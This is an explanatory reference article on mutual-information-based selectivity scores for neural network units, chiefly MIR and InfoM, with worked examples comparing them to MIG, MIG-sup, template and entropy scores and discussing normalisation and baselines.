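# Mutual-information scores for the selectivity of individual neurons and features

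## Units, factors and mutual information

The mutual information ratio (MIR) is a score between 0 and 1 that measures how specialised the individual parts of a neural network are. It comes from research on disentangled representations, which encode the separate causes of an input, such as an object's colour and size, in separate places. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and MIR is high when each number depends on only one cause. A related score, InfoM, uses the same calculation with one adjustment.

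Selectivity makes a network easier to interpret, because a neuron that follows only colour can be labelled with one word, unlike one that responds to a mixture of colour and shape. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Measuring Disentanglement* that researchers at first judged selectivity by eye, varying one number in the code and checking whether one thing or several changed in the picture the network generated. Calculating a score instead requires data whose true causes are on record, which usually means images rendered by a computer program.

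A *unit* is any part of a network whose activity on a given input is a single number, such as a neuron, a latent dimension (an entry in the short code into which some networks compress their input), or a learned feature. A *factor* is a labelled variable that generated the data. The choice of factors is partly up to the evaluator. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) used four factors for dSprites, a standard set of images of simple two-dimensional shapes: scale with 6 values, rotation with 40, and horizontal and vertical position with 32 each. The images also contain three types of shape, but the paper treated this variation as noise.

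A smaller, invented dataset makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Each picture shows one object, and a program picks its colour from 8 values, its shape from 4 and its size from 2. Every value is equally likely, and every pick is independent of the others. Independence is a simplifying assumption, but Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the standard benchmarks also sample their factors independently.

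### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If the variable's values have probabilities p, its entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which equals log₂ n for n equally likely values. In the invented dataset, colour has an entropy of 3 bits, shape 2 bits and size 1 bit. In dSprites, scale has an entropy of about 2.6 bits and rotation about 5.3 bits.

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once an observer knows some other variable:

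I(factor; unit) = H(factor) − H(factor | unit)

The last term is the average entropy left in the factor once the unit's activity is known. Suppose a unit has four levels of activity, each of which goes with two of the eight colours: level 1 with red and orange, level 2 with yellow and green, and so on. Before seeing the unit's activity, an observer has eight equally likely colours to choose from, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards two colours remain, or 1 bit, so the unit carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits about colour.

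Noise can make the mutual information a fraction of a bit. Suppose a unit is on for large objects and off for small ones, but gets each size wrong 8% of the time. About 0.4 bits of uncertainty about size then remain, so the unit carries about 0.6 bits. Mutual information is a stricter measure than accuracy, since a unit that is right 92% of the time carries only about three fifths of the information about size.

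Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. Chen and colleagues point out that when a factor has finitely many values, the mutual information cannot exceed the factor's entropy. This limit matters because two continuous variables in an exact, noiseless relationship have infinite mutual information, according to Kinney and Atwal (2013) in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*.

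Computing this number for every pair of unit and factor gives an *information table*, with a row for each unit and a column for each factor. The same table, sometimes transposed, appears throughout the literature. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) calls it the "matrix of informativeness". MIR and InfoM each reduce the table to a single number.

### Why not correlation

Correlation is more familiar and easier to compute than mutual information, but it mostly detects linear relationships. Kinney and Atwal describe Pearson correlation, the usual kind, as accurate for linear relationships with Gaussian noise and poor for noisy relationships that rise and then fall.

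The problem is worse for factors such as shape, whose values have no natural order. If four shapes are numbered 1 to 4, a unit that is on for shapes 1 and 4 and off for shapes 2 and 3 has exactly zero correlation with the shape number. If the shapes are renumbered so that the unit is on for 3 and 4 instead, the correlation rises to 0.89, although the network hasn't changed. The mutual information is 1 bit under either numbering, because knowing whether the unit is on halves the number of possible shapes.

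Mutual information also stays the same if an evaluator stretches the unit's activity, cubes it or swaps its levels, as long as the original activity can be recovered. An appendix to *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a short proof for continuous variables. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio, the joint density of the two variables divided by the product of their separate densities. A smooth, invertible change of either variable multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

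Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, explain why an evaluator would want a measure that invertible transformations leave unchanged. Training without labels does not determine whether colour comes before size in a network's code, or the scale on which either is represented. Their ideal is for the network to recover every factor, in any order, each through some invertible transformation. A measure that changed with the transformation would give a perfect result a lower score. They list correlation, linear regression weights and linear predictive accuracy as measures with this defect.

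The argument works well for identifying which factor a unit carries information about. It works less well for judging how easily the unit could be used, because scrambling the order in which the unit's values represent colours doesn't change its mutual information with colour.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

"Disentangled" covers several properties that need not go together. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, gave them the names that this literature now mostly uses:

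- *Modularity*: each unit carries information about at most one factor.
- *Compactness*: each factor sits in at most one unit (Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or a few").
- *Explicitness*: a simple predictor, usually a linear one, can read the factors from all the units together.

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams independently arrived at nearly the same three properties and called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Both sets of terms are still in use, which causes confusion because "disentanglement" can mean either the whole subject or modularity alone. The properties themselves are not much disputed, and *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) presents them as commonly agreed.

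Two small codes for the invented dataset show how modularity and compactness come apart. Entries are in bits. The first code is modular but not compact:

| Unit | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Units A2 and A3 each split the four shapes into two pairs, but along different lines, so that together they settle the shape. Each of them concerns shape alone. The second code is compact but not modular:

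| Unit | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Unit B2 has eight levels, one for each combination of shape and size. No factor is encoded across two units, but B2 encodes two factors. Both codes preserve all six bits about the object. Modularity depends on how the entries are distributed within each row, and compactness on how they are distributed within each column.

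Hsu and colleagues remark that a code with more informative units than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. If each unit concerns a single factor, at least two units must share one. This happens in trained networks. Hsu and colleagues gave their models twice as many latent dimensions as factors and tested them on datasets including Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six factors. Their best-known model is an autoencoder (a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it) whose latent dimensions can each take only ten values. On Shapes3D, it scored 0.95 for modularity and 0.55 for compactness, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

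Ridgeway and Mozer thought that low compactness was not a fault, and left compactness out of their definition of disentanglement. Their example is the orientation of an object. As a single number, an angle of 359 degrees is far from an angle of 1 degree, although the two orientations are nearly identical. Encoding the sine and cosine of the angle keeps similar orientations close together, but requires two units. Carbonneau and colleagues add that some factors, such as facial expression, are unlikely to fit on one dimension.

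In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) give a further reason, based on a model in which networks economise on energy. Replacing one neuron with four copies, each with half the activity and outgoing weights half the size, leaves the network's predictions and energy use unchanged, so such a model does not favour one neuron per factor over four.

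Chen and colleagues held that once one latent dimension captures a factor reliably, the others don't need to carry it too, and even Ridgeway and Mozer grant that compact codes are easier to interpret. Still, redundancy is the lesser problem for anyone who wants to label single units, because A2 and A3 can each be given an accurate label, unlike B2.

Explicitness is another separate property. Suppose B2's eight levels alternate between small and large objects as activity rises. The unit fully determines size, so its entry of 1.0 is correct, but a predictor with a single activity cut-off can get at most five of the eight levels right. The opposite combination is also common. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder on Shapes3D scored 0.98 for explicitness but only 0.41 for modularity. A linear predictor could recover the factors almost perfectly from all the latent dimensions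 together, although individual dimensions mixed the factors.

Modularity also does not guarantee that the code covers every factor. Without A4, the three remaining units in the first table are as modular as before, but they do not distinguish large objects from small ones. Ridgeway and Mozer made this point about their modularity score and relied on explicitness to detect such omissions.

### How the scores came about

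In 2018 Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures compactness by comparing, for each factor, the two units that carry the most information about it. The same year, Ridgeway and Mozer published a modularity score also based on mutual information. Whittington and colleagues introduced MIR in 2022. They had proved, for linear networks under certain conditions, that keeping activity nonnegative and energy use low leads to neurons that are selective for single factors. Their theory does not limit how many neurons may share a factor, whereas MIG is high only when a single neuron encodes it, so they needed a different score. They did not offer MIR as a gold standard, and they used MIG on a standard image benchmark for comparability. In 2023 Hsu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on MIR, renamed the score InfoModularity, or InfoM, after the property it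 measures. They also divided each entry of the table by the entropy of its factor before computing the score. They wrote that the MIG and MIR papers never mentioned the difference between modularity and compactness, but Whittington and colleagues define both in their appendix and state which one they want.

Later authors have chosen between the scores on these grounds. Bianchi, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position*, trained networks on images of written words and asked whether single units separate a letter's identity from its position in the word. They used MIR rather than MIG because a network can recombine letters and positions perfectly well even if several units extract the same kind of information. *GDLAM* (2026), on pretraining for robots, reports both Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score and MIG. In their review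 of the neighbouring literature on recovering true factors, Joshi and colleagues most often found metrics based on correlation and regression, so neither MIG nor InfoM is the default choice there.

### Four units

The invented dataset also needs a set of units that are less tidy than A1 to A4. The following table gives their information in bits.

| Unit | Colour (3 bits) | Shape (2 bits) | Size (1 bit) |
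|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| U2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| U3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| U4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

These are true values by stipulation, whereas an evaluator with a real network has to estimate them from samples.

U1 could be the four-level unit from the calculation above, which narrows eight colours down to two. It carries information only about colour, and leaves one bit of uncertainty about it. U2 is as informative about colour as about shape. U3 carries almost no information. For a factor with two equally likely values, 0.01 bits corresponds to guessing right about 56 times in 100 instead of 50. U4 carries 0.6 bits about colour and the same amount about size, but this is a fifth of the uncertainty about colour and three fifths of the uncertainty about size.

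## Measuring how much of a unit's information concerns one factor

All of U1's information is about colour, while U2's is half about colour and half about shape. MIR expresses this difference with a single division. It takes the largest entry in a unit's row of the information table and divides it by the sum of the row:

r = max I(factor; unit) / Σ I(factor; unit)

Both the maximum and the sum run over the factors. The result is the unit's *preferred-factor share*, and the factor with the largest entry is its preferred factor. U1 has a share of 2.0 / 2.0 = 1. The other three units each have a share of 0.5 (0.9 / 1.8 for U2, 0.02 / 0.04 for U3 and 0.6 / 1.2 for U4).

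The largest entry is never smaller than the average, so with three factors the share cannot fall below 1/3. MIR therefore rescales the share so that 1/3 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. A share of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.25.

### Why the calculation runs along rows

Whittington and colleagues needed a score that tolerates copies of a neuron. A factor may also occupy several neurons because it has more than one dimension. An animal's location, for example, has at least two coordinates, so the neurons that encode it must span at least two dimensions. Each of those neurons may still carry information only about location.

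In the modular code from the previous section, A2 and A3 are equally informative about shape, so the gap for shape is 0. The MIG of the whole code is the average of the gaps for colour (1), shape (0) and size (1), or about 0.67. The preferred-factor share is 1 for all four units.

Carbonneau and colleagues showed the same effect with codes defined by formulas rather than learned by a network. One code represented each of four angles by its cosine and sine, and two others repeated every factor two or four times. MIG was 0.0 for all three. They did not test the preferred-factor share, but it equals 1 for any unit whose row has a single non-zero entry, no matter how many other units have the same preferred factor.

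Whittington and colleagues used the score to check their theory on small linear networks trained on mixtures of six independent variables. Only networks with all three constraints (nonnegative activity, low activity energy and low weight energy) developed selective neurons, and removing any one constraint led to mixed neurons.

### Three other summaries of a row

The share is one of several ways to reduce a row to a number. The simplest alternative is to subtract the second-largest entry from the largest:

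gap = largest entry − second-largest entry

*Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (Li, Murkute and colleagues, 2020) introduced this gap as MIG-sup, a supplement to MIG, because MIG does not change when a network puts several factors into the same unit. For example, the compact code from the previous section has a perfect MIG of 1 because each factor sits entirely in one unit, even though B2 mixes shape with size. Li and colleagues divide every entry by the entropy of its factor before subtracting, so B2 has an entry of 1 for both shape and size, and a gap of 0. They recommend considering MIG and MIG-sup together, since both reach 1 only when units and factors match one to one.

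The modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer compares the row with an ideal version of itself. This template keeps the largest entry and replaces all the others with zero. The score adds up the squared differences between the row and the template, divides by the largest value that this sum can take, and subtracts the result from 1. With n factors:

template score = 1 − Σ (other entries)² / ((n − 1) × (largest entry)²)

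The template score is 1 for a unit with information about only one factor and 0 for a unit with equal information about every factor. *GDLAM* applies it to codes for robot actions. The seven factors are six continuous movements of the robot's end effector and the state of its gripper. The code has four groups of units, and the main reported score is calculated by pooling the information within each group before applying the formula. It therefore measures whether a group concerns one factor, and single units within the group could still differ.

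A further option uses entropy, this time to measure how widely a unit spreads its information over the factors. Dividing each entry by the sum of the row gives proportions p that add up to 1. Their entropy is zero if one factor has everything and log n if all factors are equal, so the score is

entropy score = 1 − (−Σ p log p) / log n

This formula comes from Eastwood and Williams's DCI framework, which applies it to importance weights from a trained predictor rather than to mutual information. *GDLAM* and *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for examining codes that combine several kinds of data, still report it in that form.

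Two papers put mutual information into the entropy formula instead. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) did so because it studied codes with around 1,000 dimensions, for which training predictors is slow. On one such code, DCI took more than 14 hours and the new score, MED, took less than 20 seconds. MED first divides each entry by its column total, which gives the unit's share of the information that all the units carry about that factor. A unit's score therefore depends on the other units. Among the four example units, U2 supplies nearly all the information about shape but only a quarter of that about colour. MED would count it as mostly a shape unit and give it 0.54, compared with 0.37 from the plain entropy formula.

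Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023), in *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, used mutual information for a different reason, which was that DCI's importance weights can overlook latents that carry information about a factor. They trained an autoencoder with eight latent dimensions on synthetic vowels generated from five factors: three formants (the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another), the pitch, and the rate at which the pitch fades. DCI's predictor attributed 99% of the importance for the first formant to a single latent. When they deleted that latent and retrained the predictor, it could still recover the formant fairly accurately from the other seven. Their score, MIDCI, replaces the importance weights with mutual information divided by the factor's entropy. By this measure, two further latents carried 14% and 9% of the information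 about the formant.

They also ranked the latents by repeatedly deleting the most important one. On average, mutual information agreed with this ranking better than DCI's weights did, but DCI came closer for some complex factors in image datasets, such as rotation. The deletion test relies on the same kind of predictor as DCI, so it isn't an independent standard.

### Where the four summaries disagree

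The table below applies all four formulas to the example units. It uses the raw entries in bits, so the gap is also in bits and can exceed 1.

| Unit | Colour, shape, size | Rescaled share | Gap | Template | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| U2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| U3 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| U4 | 0.6, 0, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

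U1 ranks first under all four formulas, but the formulas differ in how they compare U2 and U3. Half of the information in each of these two units concerns its preferred factor, so their shares are equal. The other half concerns a single factor in U2 but is divided between two factors in U3. This division reduces the sum of squares and increases the entropy, so U3 has a higher template score than U2 but a lower entropy score.

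Neither order is wrong. Someone who wants a short description of each unit would prefer U2, because it needs two words and U3 needs three, while someone who wants the preferred factor to stand out from every other factor would prefer U3. The preferred-factor share does not rank either unit above the other, because it depends only on the largest entry and the total.

The gap depends on even less of the row, only its two largest entries. A unit with entries of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 has the same gap as one with 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, although the second unit also carries information about a third factor. The second unit's rescaled share is 0.25, against 0.50 for the first. Hsu and colleagues chose the ratio for InfoM because, they argued, the smaller entries should affect the score, and *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) adopted the same formula. Carbonneau and colleagues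 object to metrics that drop to 0 when a unit concerns two factors, because such metrics cannot distinguish that unit from one that concerns every factor. The gap has this defect whenever the two largest entries are equal, whereas the other three scores reach 0 only when all the entries are equal.

The template score errs in the other direction. Because of the squaring, an entry one tenth the size of the largest lowers the score only a hundredth as much as an entry equal to the largest would. A unit with 1 bit about its preferred factor and 0.1 bits about each of the other two scores 0.99. When there are many factors, even a large amount of information about a second factor lowers the score only slightly. With the seven factors in *GDLAM*, a unit with its information divided evenly between two of them would score 0.83. Carbonneau and colleagues found the template score too high in most of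 their experiments.

The same slightly leaky unit has a rescaled share of only 0.75. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that MIR looks low even for nearly perfect codes because it divides by the sum of all the entries. (They contrast it with the gap in MIG, but the gap they describe, between a neuron's two best factors, is the one in MIG-sup.) The unit's entropy score is lower still, at 0.48. A fairly clean code can therefore have a MIR of 0.75, whereas U3 is the unit with that template score.

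These disagreements also arise in trained networks. The next table applies the formulas to three latents from Zhang and colleagues' MIDCI table, whose entries are fractions of each factor's entropy, rounded to two decimals.

| Latent | Formants 1, 2 and 3, pitch, fade | Rescaled share | Gap | Template | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
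| 1 | 0.14, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.12, 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Latent 0 scores well on every measure. Latent 1 has a nearly perfect template score, although more than a third of the total in its row concerns factors other than the first formant. Latent 1 ranks above latent 7 by share but below it by entropy score, because latent 7 divides its information between two factors, while latent 1 also has a little information about every factor besides the first formant.

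None of the four formulas accounts for correlations between factors. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose colour depends on its type. A unit that responds only to colour also carries information about the type of fruit, so its share falls below 1 even though it is tuned to a single factor. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proposes a conditional version of InfoM that leaves out information about one factor that the unit's tuning to another can explain.

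### Strength of tuning

Multiplying every entry in a row by the same positive number c leaves the preferred-factor share unchanged:

(c × largest entry) / (c × sum of the row) = largest entry / sum of the row

The share therefore measures how a unit's information divides among the factors, not how much information the unit carries. U1 has a share of 1 even though it leaves one bit of uncertainty about colour. Suppose U1 responds normally to one picture in ten, chosen at random, and stays at a separate resting level for the rest. It then carries a tenth as much information, or 0.2 bits about colour, but its share is still 1.

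Ordinary noise rarely reduces all the entries in the same proportion, so it can change the share in either direction. For example, B2, which mixes shape and size, has a share of 2/3. If small and large objects alternate along its eight levels, blurring the levels together in neighbouring pairs removes all the information about size but none about shape. B2's share then rises to 1, even though the unit carries less information than before.

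The template and entropy scores have the same invariance, since c cancels in both. *GDLAM* adds a small constant to the denominator of the template score to prevent division by zero. This makes the invariance slightly inexact and gives a unit with no information a perfect score of 1.

By contrast, multiplying the row by c also multiplies the gap by c. The gap is therefore high only for units that are both selective and informative, and a low value may mean that either quality is missing. In Carbonneau and colleagues' experiment with cosines and sines, each unit concerned exactly one angle, and the template score was 1.0, but MIG-sup was 0.7. The gap fell short of 1 because one unit alone does not determine the angle. For example, the sine of 30 degrees equals the sine of 150 degrees.

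Invariance helps in deciding what a unit is about, because a unit with little information can still be mainly about colour. The drawback is that units like U3, which carries almost no information, get the same share as U2. In a real network, entries as small as U3's may be only sampling error, and dividing by their sum makes chance differences look like a preference. Carbonneau and colleagues observed this with the template score, which came out too high even when they replaced the code with pure noise. MIR keeps the ratio but leaves inactive neurons out of the average, while DCI, MIDCI and MED give less weight to units with little information.

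## Normalising for the number and size of the factors

MIR turns the shares of the individual units into one score by averaging them and rescaling the result. With F factors, the full formula is

MIR = (mean share − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F)

The mean is over the active units. With F factors, the smallest possible share is 1/F (1/3 for three factors), which occurs when a unit has the same amount of information about every factor. Subtracting 1/F moves this worst case to 0, and dividing by 1 − 1/F keeps the best case at 1. Without the correction, a mean share of 0.5 would be the lowest possible result for a dataset with two factors but a fairly good one for a dataset with ten.

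If U3 counts as inactive and drops out, the shares of U1, U2 and U4 are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.667, so MIR is (0.667 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.5.

### Comparing datasets with different numbers of factors

The correction fixes the two ends of the scale, but a value between them can mean different things for different F. Suppose a unit leaks: it carries some information about its preferred factor, and a fraction d of that amount about each of the others. Its share is then 1 / (1 + (F − 1)d), which rescales to

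score = (1 − d) / (1 + (F − 1)d)

With a leak of 5% (d = 0.05), the score is 0.90 for two factors, 0.76 for six and 0.66 for ten. This calculation and the next are this reference's own. They fit the remark by Whittington and colleagues that MIR looks low even when disentanglement is nearly perfect. Their linear networks had six factors, so a 5% leak to each of the other five would have lowered a unit's score by about a quarter.

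The lower score for ten factors is partly justified, because nine leaks of 5% add up to 45% of the information about the preferred factor, compared with 5% when there is only one other factor. It may suit an evaluator who cares about the total, but the gap or the template score is better for checking whether any other factor comes close to the preferred one. In this example, the gap is always 95% of the largest entry and the template score is always 0.9975, whatever the value of F. The entropy score drops even more steeply than MIR, from 0.72 for two factors to 0.43 for ten.

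More factors can also raise the score. A unit that divides its information evenly between two factors has a share of 0.5 however many other factors there are. The rescaled score is 0 if those two are the only factors, 0.40 if there are six in total and 0.44 if there are ten.

The second calculation concerns units with no tendency to specialise. Suppose a unit's information is split among the factors at random, with every possible split equally likely. One way to draw such a split is to switch on F light bulbs whose lifetimes are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and to divide each lifetime by the sum of them all. On average the first bulb fails after 1/F, the second after a further 1/(F − 1), and so on, so the longest lifetime averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/F. The sum of the lifetimes averages F and is independent of the proportions. The expected largest share is therefore

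(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/F) / F

After rescaling, the value is 0.50 for two factors, 0.29 for six and 0.21 for ten. The next table compares the three cases.

| Factors | 5% leak to every other factor | Even split between two factors | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

A score of 0 therefore means exactly equal information about all factors, which a random split would rarely produce. For three factors, a random split scores 0.42 on average, so the three example units' score of 0.5 is only slightly above chance.

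The same caution applies to published scores. Hsu and colleagues report InfoM scores, which use the same correction, for four image datasets with six to nine factors. The table compares their scores for an ordinary autoencoder and their quantised one, whose latents take only ten values, with the average for random splits.

| Dataset | Factors | Random split | Ordinary autoencoder | Quantised autoencoder |
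|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 6 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 7 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 9 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Random splits would produce a good part of the ordinary autoencoder's scores of about 0.4, so those scores don't mean that its units are 40% of the way to perfect modularity. Its scores on Shapes3D, which has six factors, and Isaac3D, which has nine, are nearly the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. But a unit that leaks evenly would need leaks of 19% to get the Shapes3D score and 13% to get the Isaac3D score.

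Hsu and colleagues average the four results, which gives 0.76 for the quantised autoencoder. *Tripod* (2024), on a later method that combines three such design constraints, also reports an average InfoM score, 0.78 over four image benchmarks. Such averages rank methods fairly when all are tested on the same datasets, because the numbers of factors are then the same for every method. They are harder to interpret on their own or to compare with an average over other datasets.

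### Measuring a baseline

The figures above are only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because real units may not split their information uniformly at random. An evaluator can measure a baseline for the network and dataset being tested in either of two ways.

One way to measure the effect of sampling error alone on MIR is to shuffle the factor labels among the inputs and recompute the score. Shuffling destroys any real relationship between units and factors, but the estimated information does not drop to zero. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) explain in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that mutual information cannot be negative, so chance fluctuations in a finite sample can only push it above zero.

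The other comparison is to replace the units with random mixtures of themselves, for example by applying a random rotation to the code. A rotation is invertible, so the code keeps all its information, but each unit becomes an arbitrary direction in it. If the original units score no higher than the rotated ones, the network has no tendency to align its units with the factors. This comparison is usually the more informative one for a trained network, since hardly anyone doubts that the units carry some information.

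Shuffled baselines are common in evaluating clustering, where mutual information measures how well an algorithm's groups match known ones. Jerdee and colleagues describe an adjusted mutual information that subtracts the average value for random groupings with the same group sizes. *Identification of Interpretable Clusters and Associated Signatures in Breast Cancer Single-Cell Data* compares clusters of cells with the tumours they came from, and divides the mutual information by the shuffled value instead of subtracting it.

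Dividing MIR by a baseline would be a poor choice because the maximum score would again depend on F. With the random-split averages as the baseline, a perfect code would score 2 for two factors and 4.7 for ten. The formula (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline) keeps a perfect code at 1 and moves the baseline to 0. It would change the ordinary autoencoder's score from 0.41 to 0.17 on Shapes3D and from 0.42 to 0.25 on Isaac3D. Reporting the baseline next to the original score is simpler and lets readers make the adjustment themselves.

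### Factors with different numbers of values

The 1/F correction treats all factors alike, but they can differ greatly in size. *NMINE* (2026), on estimating normalised mutual information with neural networks, notes that the range of mutual information depends on the entropies of the variables, which makes it hard to tell whether a given value is large or small. In MPI3D, a dataset of pictures of a real robot arm holding objects, each of the arm's two position coordinates has 40 values, or 5.3 bits, while the object's size has two values, or 1 bit.

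MIR uses raw bits, so large factors can dominate it. For example, a unit that fully identifies the object's size and removes a fifth of the uncertainty about one coordinate of the arm carries 1 bit about size and 1.06 bits about the coordinate. Under MIR, the unit's preferred factor is the coordinate, with a share of 0.52, although most people who looked at its activity would call it a size detector.

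InfoM avoids this by dividing each entry by the entropy of its factor before computing the share:

normalised entry = I(factor; unit) / H(factor)

InfoM = (mean normalised share − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F)

Here the normalised share is the largest normalised entry in a unit's row divided by the sum of the row. The entropies of 3, 2 and 1 bits give the following values for the three active example units.

| Unit | Colour | Shape | Size | Share from bits | Normalised share |
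|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| U2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| U4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The mean normalised share is 0.783, so InfoM is (0.783 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.675, compared with a MIR of 0.5. In bits, U2 and U4 each had two equally large entries. After normalisation, U2's largest entry is for shape and U4's is for size, because the same number of bits is a larger share of a small factor's entropy than of a large one's.

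Normalisation can also lower the score. A unit with 1.5 bits about colour and 0.5 bits about size has a share of 0.75 in bits, but it removes half the uncertainty about each factor, so its normalised share is 0.5. A more extreme case is a single unit with 64 levels, one for every combination of colour, shape and size, which is as unspecialised as a unit can be. Its entries in bits are 3, 2 and 1. MIR gives it 0.25 because colour has more values than the other factors, while InfoM gives it 0.

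Normalisation would not have changed any share in the networks that Whittington and colleagues used to test their linear theory, because all six factors had the same distribution.

### Why the factor's entropy

Hsu and colleagues took this divisor from Chen and colleagues' MIG, and they give two reasons for preferring it to the alternatives. First, the result has a direct meaning as the proportion of a factor's uncertainty that the unit removes, so it runs from 0 to 1 for any model. Second, it does not require the entropy of the unit. Many units have continuous activity, and the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale and can be negative.

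The main alternatives are symmetric because they divide by some average of the two variables' entropies. Jerdee and colleagues argue against these for clustering, where one variable is the known grouping and the other is an algorithm's output. A symmetric divisor changes with the output, which biases comparisons between algorithms. In their tests on networks with known communities, traditional measures favoured algorithms that found too many groups. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the true grouping alone. They see the resulting asymmetry as an advantage, because one variable can determine another without the reverse being true, as a person's city determines their country.

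The same argument applies to units that encode more than one factor. B2, the unit with one level for each combination of shape and size, has an entropy of 3 bits and determines both factors completely. Dividing by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies gives 0.8 for shape and 0.5 for size, whereas dividing by the factor's entropy gives 1 for both.

With some symmetric divisors, the objection is weaker for a share than for a single entry. *Accurate estimation of the normalized mutual information of multidimensional data* (2024) divides the mutual information by the geometric mean of the entropies, by analogy with Pearson correlation. The unit's entropy appears in every entry of its row, so it cancels out of the share. This leaves the mutual information divided by the square root of the factor's entropy, a compromise between MIR and InfoM. For B2 the share would be 0.59, compared with 0.67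 in bits and 0.50 under InfoM.

### Continuous factors

InfoM's divisor works for continuous units but still requires discrete factors. The usual counterpart of entropy for a continuous variable with density p(x) is differential entropy:

h = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

The differential entropy of a variable spread evenly over a range of width w is log₂ w. A position spread evenly over one metre therefore has a differential entropy of 0 bits if length is measured in metres, and 6.6 bits if it is measured in centimetres. If the range is half a metre, the entropy in metres is −1 bit. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy would give an undefined result when the entropy is 0 bits and a negative one when it is −1 bit. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that differential entropy is not a meaningful measure of information by itself, since such a measure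 should neither be negative nor depend on the choice of units. Mutual information is never negative and does not depend on the units, so MIR can still use it in raw form.

Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) warn in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* that MIG's normalisation can become numerically unstable for continuous variables. InfoM has the same divisor. In place of MIG, they match factors to latents to maximise the total mutual information, which they do not normalise. This total measures how much information about the factors survives in the latents, which is a different property from modularity.

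The common solution is to divide the factor's range into steps and treat it as discrete. The entropy is then positive, but it depends on the number of steps. According to *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022), the entropy of the discretised variable is the differential entropy minus the logarithm of the step width, so halving the width adds one bit. The robot arm's x coordinate has 40 values in MPI3D and 8 in Isaac3D. A unit that identifies only which quarter of the range the arm is in carries 2 bits in both cases, but its normalised entry is 0.38 with 40 values and 0.67 with 8. With a thousand values it would be 0.2. The weight InfoM gives to a factor therefore depends partly on how finely the dataset's makers divided it.

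*Accurate estimation of the normalized mutual information of multidimensional data* uses a remedy from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which compares the density with a reference density that changes with the units in the same way. The units cancel, but someone has to choose the reference, just as they have to choose the number of steps.

The conditional version of InfoM in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* keeps the 1/F correction and is likewise restricted to discrete factors. It divides by the entropy that remains in a factor once all the others are known, which is the ordinary entropy if the factors are independent. If one factor fully determines another, as the type of fruit may determine its colour, the remaining entropy is zero and the normalised entry is undefined. The paper also gives a version that counts only the information a linear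 predictor can use. This version accepts continuous factors but ignores nonlinear relationships.

### Reporting both scores

MIR uses the share in bits, which shows which factor a unit's activity carries the most information about. InfoM uses the normalised share, which shows how fully the unit determines one factor compared with the others. U4 is an even mixture by MIR and mainly a size unit by InfoM, and both descriptions are accurate.

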